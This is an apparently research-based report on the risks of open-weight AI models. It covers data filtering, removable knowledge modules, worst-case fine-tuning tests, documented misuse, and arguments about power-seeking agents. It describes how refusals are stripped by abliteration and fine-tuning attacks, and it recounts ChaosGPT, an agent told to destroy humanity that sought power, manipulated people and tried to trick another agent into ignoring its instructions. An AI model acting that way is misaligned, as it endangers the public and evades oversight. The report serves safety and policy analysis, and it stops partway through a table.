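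Such defences may still stop people with little skill or patience, and Qi and colleagues accept that they can make attacks harder. But once one person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it for free. To protect a popular model, a defence would have to stop the most capable person willing to share a modified version, which is much harder than stopping a typical user.

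### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can intervene earlier by filtering the pretraining data. A model that was never trained on detailed material about biological weapons has little hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data, and others from data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

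Having a language model read hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computation, so the researchers built a two-stage filter. They had an existing model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared about 92% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the rest, they trained a small classifier to separate worrying documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

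The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there. Both versions must have discarded a lot of harmless science, but the researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

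A model can score well above chance on the standard test of knowledge related to biological weapons without having that knowledge. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge in related areas, and always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the competing answers together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

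The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores.

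This is the best evidence that a safeguard in the weights can last, but 10,000 steps cost an attacker little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, which costs about $100 at the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier for a similar processor. A state or a large criminal group could spend thousands of times as much. Casper and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable training text might limit attackers more than computing does, but they say nobody knows how large a barrier it is.

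The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the models could answer about half of the standard questions, and did not turn them into assistants or agents. Answering questions about biology is much easier than carrying out a laboratory project. The researchers describe their results as a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve, since someone else might find a better attack. AISI rates data filtering among the most important protections for open-weight models, but it helped run the study, so its opinion is not independent support.

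### When the information is in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself.

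Circuit breaking is a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal response to dangerous text. Combining it with filtering stopped the models from using the summaries, but fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking. No model in the study resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives only limited help in this situation, because a person who can supply the right paper could read it without the model. However, knowing what to search for takes skill. Casper and colleagues point out that experts find answers in their field more easily than other people do. They expect the same of models, although they knew of no direct test in large ones. Questions that can be answered from a single summary can't settle this, because a real project would involve choosing among hundreds of papers and noticing which ones contradict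 each other. A model without background knowledge might do that badly.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology in addition to filtering its training data. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added these to the training data. This did not work better than filtering alone, and often raised the model's scores. The false documents may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

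### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens consists of precise facts found in a small share of the text on the internet. A model can learn law, programming and most of medicine without these facts. That is why O'Brien and colleagues could remove less than a tenth of their training documents and see no loss of general ability.

Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice the programmer's mistake. It needs the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks from the training data, but a model that programs well might work out similar methods, or read about them when given a search tool. Removing programming as well would make the model useless for one of its main jobs. Casper and colleagues list the overlap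 between attacking and defending computer systems as an open problem for filtering.

Filtering also seems to do little to prevent habits, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts depend on a few documents, while a habit can arise from almost anything, which fits the results so far.

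If they are right, filtering offers little protection against someone who tells a model to seek power. The model doesn't need rare facts to accept that goal, and customers want most of the skills it would use to pursue it, such as planning, persuasion, programming and managing money. Filtering could still limit the damage by keeping the model from learning some of the most dangerous methods, such as how to make a biological weapon.

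Even for scientific knowledge, results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that a form of filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and that other attempts have failed on narrower scientific topics. Developers rarely publish what they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether these attempts failed because the filters were poor or because the method is limited. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

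### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the sensitive knowledge for all users, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one version for the public and another for a trusted laboratory would have to train two models, at enormous cost. To avoid this, Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, developed a method called GRAM with researchers at Anthropic. It collects each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete.

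A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM adds a few smaller blocks, called modules, beside it, with one for each sensitive subject. If E₁ is the main block, E₂ to Eₙ are the modules and h is the layer's input, the combined output of the blocks is

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h).

Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and the main block is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main block and the virology module make the prediction together. The training program then always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the main weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the text is about something else, the program adjusts the main weights and occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without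 it. Deleting the virology module later removes most of what the model learned about virology.

Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge remains after deletion by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A perfect deletion would give a score near 0 on virology and near 1 on everything else. The actual virology score stays well above 0, because general knowledge of English and science helps the model predict any paper.

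Roland and colleagues first trained a tiny model on children's stories covering 48 topics. When they deleted the module for one topic, the model did about as badly on it as a model that had never seen such stories. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data, and the models lost little ability in other areas. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run can produce 16 versions of a model.

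GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label. The average score on the deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower means better removal). A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the researchers left all the modules on for unlabelled text. They think the virology module, which already specialised in the subject, absorbed most of what those papers taught. This could matter in practice because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

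There is much less evidence that GRAM resists attack. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, and better than a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But the researchers say a larger attack would probably recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

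Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked better as the models grew. The attack also recovered less, partly because it stayed the same size while the models and their training data got bigger. But these scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and a larger model with its virology module deleted still predicted virology text better than a smaller one did.

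GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from scientific papers about cybersecurity, while the main weights learned from ordinary computer code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers. The researchers measured only prediction and did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program, so the result does not show that GRAM solves the problem that makes hacking hard to filter.

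For an open release, a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing and keep the complete model for approved users. The public version would have the same strengths and limits as a filtered model, including the ability to use information in a prompt. The developer would have to keep the complete version from leaking. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as early research that the company has not used in any Claude model and may never use. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

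### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a developer can't rely on safeguards in the weights, it can instead estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

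They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web during this training, so the test accounted for the kind of outside information that defeats filtering. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The training was meant to add skill as well as remove refusals.

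The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. In both fields, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. Compared with other open-weight models, the modified gpt-oss added at most slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

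This approach has an advantage over testing refusals because its conclusion holds even if the model stops refusing altogether. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an attacker with more time or a newer training method, like the one in *s1*, might have made the model more capable than OpenAI did.

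Most importantly, the result applies only to gpt-oss, not to open-weight models in general. It was reassuring because gpt-oss was not strong enough to become very dangerous even with expert training. A stronger model might need little extra training to surpass o3. On AISI's short cyber tasks, for instance, GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model much newer than o3. The comparison with other open-weight models is even less stable, because it only tests whether a release adds much to what is already public. Each release in a series could add little enough to pass, while the abilities available to everyone kept rising. The tests also covered only biology and hacking, so they don't measure how well a modified gpt-oss could raise money, persuade people or keep itself running.

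## What misuse of open-weight models has been documented?

The best documented harm from open-weight models is the production of sexual images of children. Offenders make them with modified image models, and in 2025 alone investigators found thousands of such AI-generated images and videos. Misuse of open-weight models for cybercrime and terrorism is much less documented. Most known cases involve closed services, and the evidence about open-weight models comes mainly from laboratory tests and from online discussions and advertisements of such models.

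A confirmed harm shows that people have used a model to hurt others. A confirmed attempt shows that someone wanted to, but not that the model helped them enough to succeed. A laboratory test shows what a model will produce for a researcher, which can reveal a danger early, but not that any criminal has used the model or would find its answers useful.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to view child sexual abuse imagery and works to remove it from the internet. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026). They found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. They put 65% of these videos in the most extreme category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year. Girls made up 97% of the victims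 in the illegal AI images.

The total grew much less than the number of videos, rising by 14% from 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the total includes the videos, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, so the main change in 2025 was a move from images to video. The number of reports containing realistic AI imagery rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover many images, which may be why reports grew so much faster than the total.

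None of these figures measures how much of the material exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also says that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which is a plausible cause of the increase. AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the charity handles.

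The counts don't show which model made each item either, so the link to open weights comes from other evidence. An image file can contain traces of the software that made it, but offenders can remove them. Drawing on the charity's earlier work and other research, Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. In December 2025, the charity's analysts examined one dark-web forum and found 202 custom models on offer. Some produced likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors or well-known child athletes. These models are small files that work with a general image model and run offline. People can share them privately, so taking down one copy achieves little.

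A closed service could have produced some of this material. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to make such images despite their safeguards, and the charity criticises companies for launching image generators without adequate protection. But a closed service's operator can block such requests and refuse to host a custom model of a particular child, while someone with a private copy can keep producing images of the same victim for years.

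### Cybercrime

Companies and governments have documented a lot of cybercrime that involves AI, but they have tied little of it to open-weight models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence and security institute, gives three recent examples:

- In May 2026, Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. It had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with help from AI.
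- In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware and to steal passwords and data.
- In July, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network based in Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate police.

RUSI concludes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed-weight models. This is strong evidence that criminals do not need open weights. The Cambodian network, for example, ran its frauds with a service that anyone can open in a browser.

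Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These variants show that somebody thought them worth making, but they don't identify a victim. WXXI News describes an exchange that the security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, a program that automates the removal of refusals from open-weight models. The exchange shows criminal interest, but not that anyone made the calls. A closed service might have worked just as well, since the Cambodian network used one for similar frauds.

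Open-weight models have shown more ability in laboratory tests than in documented crimes. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites the offensive cyber skills of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in OCCULT, a set of tests from the American research organisation MITRE. In 2026, British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI. The evaluators tested Kimi K3 through a hosted service, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. A criminal could have used Kimi K3 for much of the attack, but would have got further with a leading closed model if they could get past its safeguards.

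### Extremists and terrorists

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes interviews she conducted in 2025 and early 2026 with former members of the group, 27 of them according to the reprint in Homeland Security News Wire. They said that since 2023 the group had used "major frontier systems" to operate captured weapons, make its bombs more lethal, learn from failed attacks and keep its activities secret. They also said that AI had played an important part in how the group learned to turn drones into weapons.

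That phrase suggests the leading commercial services, though it could also include open-weight models. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and the interviews can't show how many people died because of the AI's help. Juelich also reports that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. If she is right, armed groups have already received substantial help from closed services.

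*Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involve at least 11 different tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and a link to a death doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

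There is one clear extremist case involving a model without safeguards. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, a self-described Nazi gave such a model a persona and sold access to it as a chatbot for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. If he had used a closed service, the company could have shut the chatbot down. The sale of a dangerous tool is weaker evidence of misuse than a plot in which somebody used it.

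Apart from that chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This appears to conflict with the organisation's own record of more than 30 plots and attacks, unless it covers only models with their safeguards removed. If so, the group that has looked hardest for terrorist use of such models has found one example.

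Other reports are even weaker evidence. The Counter Extremism Project, an American nonprofit, found someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research blowing up Trump Tower. The person may have been boasting, and "uncensored" doesn't identify a model or even show that its weights were public.

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that Hugging Face hosts more abliterated models than models with safeguards removed in other ways, WXXI News reports. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist there, worries less about the information these models provide than about their enthusiastic tone. Some respond to a plan to build a bomb with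 cheerful praise, and he fears this praise could draw an isolated person further into violence.

*Guardrails Under Test* develops the same concern and argues that small pieces of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from observing models' responses, not from following the people who used them. The concern also extends beyond open-weight models, since some parents have accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

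### What the terrorism tests measured

Tech Against Terrorism has also run two rounds of laboratory tests. In the pilot, its researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked each question once, without follow-ups or jailbreaks. By their assessment, about a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% when the same technical requests gave research as the reason. Two models without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

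The second round used 627 questions and ranked 134 models, according to LBC. CBS News reports that three in five models failed, though a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. Open-weight and closed models scored about the same overall, but every abliterated model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 as published and about 3 after abliteration.

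These results confirm that people can remove refusals almost completely, but they don't show how dangerous the resulting model is. The score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. A weak model that complies with everything can score close to zero and still give bad advice. Responding to the tests, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", since refusals also block legitimate work.

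The number of stripped models is a poor measure of misuse for the same reason. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The count doesn't show who downloaded the models or why.

Closed services can fail similar tests. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on November 18, 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. A determined person may not need an open-weight model to get written advice of this kind. Researchers have used controlled trials to study how much either kind of model adds to an ordinary internet search.

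### Why most known cases involve closed models

RUSI's finding could mean that closed models are better or easier to use, that the use of open models is harder to detect, or that criminals haven't switched to open models yet. More than one may be true.

Closed models have practical advantages over open-weight ones. In AISI's tests, they led on cyber tasks by four to seven months, and using one takes only an account and a web browser. An open-weight model of similar strength needs expensive machines or a company willing to host it. The Government Accountability Office also found that the safeguards on closed services let a lot of misuse through. A fraudster who already gets enough help from ChatGPT has little reason to set up a private copy of an open-weight model.

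However, closed models would be overrepresented in the record even if criminals used both kinds equally. Most of the detailed reports come from developers, who can report misuse only of services they can monitor. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use private copies. This is detection bias, in which the way people find cases affects which cases they find.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let s be the share of all misuse that involves open-weight models, and suppose that a case on a closed service is k times as likely to come to light. The open-weight share of known cases is then

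s / (s + k(1 − s)).

As a hypothetical example, say 5% of known cases involved open-weight models. If misuse of open-weight and closed models were equally easy to detect, the true share would also be 5%. If misuse of closed models were 20 times as likely to come to light, the true share would be about half. Nobody knows the actual ratio, so RUSI's finding describes known misuse and can't establish how much misuse of each kind takes place.

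Evidence that doesn't depend on developers helps test these explanations. Internet Watch Foundation analysts start with abuse images they find online, whatever software made them, and open-weight models appear to dominate in that field. This supports the idea that developers' reports miss a lot. But Juelich interviewed former members of a terrorist group, and they described major frontier systems. They could have told her about a private model as easily as a commercial one, so their accounts suggest that detection bias isn't the whole explanation.

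The difference may be due to what the users needed. Boko Haram apparently used commercial services to get technical advice, much of which might look innocent one question at a time. People who make abuse imagery want something that a responsible service should always refuse, and they often want a custom model of a particular child. If so, open weights are most attractive where a closed service refuses reliably or can't be adapted, and better safeguards on closed services could push some users towards open-weight models.

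Two cases show signs of such movement. The operator who gave scientists covert access to Claude turned to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and the surveillance platform in Mali ran a language model on its owner's premises. Anthropic was able to disclose both cases because the people involved had also used Claude. Someone who used only a private model would have been much harder to find.

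Criminals may also need more time to adopt the strongest open-weight models, which are only months old. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. A RUSI commentary calls for police and policymakers to prepare before criminals routinely use these models in serious crime.

Researchers disagree about whether terrorists will switch to open-weight models. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a private model without safeguards has nearly all those qualities and is also hard to detect. For now, that description fits a small model on a laptop better than Kimi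 K3, which is more capable but needs a cluster of specialised processors.

The advantages of closed services and the limits of detection probably both contribute to RUSI's finding, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Detection bias would be the better explanation if open-weight cases became common in seized computers and interviews while developers continued to report mainly closed ones. If investigators examined many seized computers and rarely found open-weight models, the finding would probably reflect what criminals actually use.

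### The Belfer Center's predictions

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and work out how. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to a future attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Its authors include Juelich and Stephen Casper, lead author of the paper on technical problems with open-weight models, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

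In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explained why he expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He reasons that developers of closed models can combine training, filters and user monitoring into strong protection, while developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable tools.

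An attack of that size carried out with a well-protected closed model would count against the prediction. But after an attack, people could easily conclude that the safeguards must have been poor because they failed, and then no closed model could ever be a counterexample. To avoid this, independent testers would have to rate the safeguards beforehand. Investigators would also have to identify the model and agree that it made a real contribution to the attack. If the model was a private copy, identifying it might require the attacker's computer. Even then, a single counterexample would weaken the prediction but not refute it, because the prediction is only about what is probable.

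The prediction covers both open-weight models and poorly protected closed ones, without ranking open-weight models higher. The Government Accountability Office's results suggest that the poorly protected closed models may include some of the most popular services. An attack using a closed chatbot could therefore confirm the prediction without providing evidence that open weights are dangerous.

Casper's forecast about timing is easier to check, because evaluators can give open-weight and closed models the same tasks. He told the Harvard Gazette that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models stay about six months behind. If the best open-weight models are still clearly weaker at the end of the year, his timing will have been wrong, though perhaps by only a few months.

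He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less public research and no major AI-assisted incident has occurred. He said that in an attack in India, models had been a source of advice on making toxic substances such as ricin. He didn't name the models, so the case can't be counted as evidence about open weights.

### Rarer and graver misuse

Documented cases of abuse imagery show that some people will adapt open-weight models for serious crimes, share the results and keep using them after others object. These cases are weak evidence of whether such people could carry out a complicated attack. An abusive image does harm as soon as someone makes it, but a biological attack also requires materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the pathogen, and a long cyberattack can fail at any of dozens of steps.

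The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 people had each made a serious, independent attempt with an open-weight model and all had failed, that would show with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was below about 0.3%. With ten attempts, the limit would be about 26%. Nobody knows how many people have tried, and most of those who did would have used weaker models than the ones now available. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American policy institute CSIS, predicts that the effects on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. The known cases are mostly common crimes, which fits that forecast, but the record would look much the same shortly before a rare and very serious crime.

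None of these cases involved someone telling an open-weight model to gain power for itself. In 2023, someone told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, which is closer to that kind of instruction, but the agent ran on a closed model.

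## Will someone eventually give such a model the goal of gaining power?

A user already gave an AI agent this goal in April 2023, when they told ChaosGPT to establish global dominance and destroy humanity. It achieved almost nothing. More such attempts are almost certain, because typing the instruction takes a few minutes. A serious, sustained attempt with a model strong enough to succeed is much less certain. People who expect one usually argue that a public model has so many users that even a very rare motive will turn up among them.

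### From careless builders to malicious users

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders planned to make their work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single, far stronger AI with nothing to counteract it. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) was an early reply.

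Alexander asked readers to imagine a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from Model T Ford parts, but that would destroy half the world if the builder made a mistake. Publishing the instructions would stop any country from monopolising the bomb, but the first clumsy builder would cause a catastrophe. He was less afraid of Dr. Evil than of "Dr. Amoral", who skips safety tests to finish first. A careful team might spend years testing an AI before switching it on, but if it had published its research, the most careless person in the world could switch on the same system at once.

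The argument depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time, and on such an AI being hard to control. Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness made sense because it would keep any one group from gaining too much power.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, made a similar argument in an email quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He wrote that if both conditions held, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Most careless people would not have that much hardware. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise answered Alexander by pointing to the computing resources that the first human-level AI would require.

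Alexander has since changed his position and describes himself as neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He says that he and other early critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading developer. In practice, he writes, people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it. That is a little too strong, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved one for about $21 of computing. But few people can train a model that beats the best existing ones, so the original argument is now much weaker. The current argument is mainly about what people will do with a finished model.

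### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that somebody will misuse any sufficiently easy means of destruction. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

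His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation. One person probably could not have destroyed civilisation, but hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world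 output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that punishment would not deter them and that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. He gives no survey or crime data for this estimate, but argues from the diversity of human character. If every randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do a thing, a large enough population will contain someone who does.

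Someone wanting to do this is not enough to make the technology a threat to civilisation. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. One produces a single small nuclear bomb, and he thinks most cities would probably survive its discovery. The other produces a disease that can kill billions after one release, and he expects it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. A technology that does more damage with each success can threaten civilisation even if success is harder to achieve. An AI agent told to seek power is very easy to start, but whether it is a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, depends on how often such an agent would succeed and how much harm one success would do.

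The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, poisons, computer hacking or several other means of harm. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of data is a fair objection to treating the trend as established, but it counts for less against a technology that would depart from past patterns, because past data would not show the change coming.

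In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes what he considers the simplest way a rogue AI could arise: someone discovers a recipe for one, the recipe becomes generally accessible, and "one or a few genocidal humans" follow it. He adds that knowing how to build a safe AI would not by itself prevent someone else from building a dangerous one.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio divides the argument into statements for experts to consider separately. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. The second is that, if the first is true and society and regulation don't change in relevant ways, someone will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved. This second statement is only about whether someone will try, so it can be true even if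 every attempt fails. People often mistake evidence that someone will try for evidence that they will succeed.

Some people now make the broader claim that someone will try every possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive. There are far more possible uses than people to try them, so this can't be literally true, but it is more plausible for uses that are easy to think of and attempt, such as telling an agent to take over the world.

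### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that turned a language model into an agent. Auto-GPT prompted the model to divide a goal into smaller tasks and carried them out with tools such as web search. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the program used GPT-3.5, a closed-weight model, through OpenAI's official service. Anyone could copy and change the program, but OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT's access to the model.

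The user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, manipulate humanity, and attain immortality. The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which the program doesn't stop to ask for approval. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that the user was first shown a warning that the program might run forever or do things they would not usually authorise.

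ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It generated the conclusion that it needed more power before it could obtain such a weapon, and that manipulating people was the best way to gain that power. It then started using Twitter. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it also started a second agent, powered by GPT-3.5, to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google.

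When Vice reported the case, ChaosGPT had produced only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers. The program could browse the web, save files and run computer code, but it never came up with a workable plan. Removing the model's refusals would have helped with the second agent, but ChaosGPT also had no money, no weapons and hardly any audience, and GPT-3.5 was poor at long tasks. The open-weight models of 2026 are much better at long tasks, as AISI's simulated network attacks show.

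ChaosGPT is good evidence that people will give an agent such a goal. Soon after Auto-GPT appeared, someone used it to create ChaosGPT and published a video of the agent running. This is weaker evidence of how many people would do so seriously. The user may have wanted attention more than to end humanity, and someone with a real plan would have had good reason not to post a video. Even a goal given as a joke could be dangerous if the agent were capable enough, because the agent would receive the same instructions whatever the user's motive.

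### The chance that somebody tries

The formula for the risk of a leak also works for users. If a model has N users, and each independently has a probability p of giving it a power-seeking goal, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Nobody knows p, so the values below are invented. N is 3 million, about the monthly downloads Casper and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120b. The last column assumes, again without evidence, that one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

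| Chance that a given user tries | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
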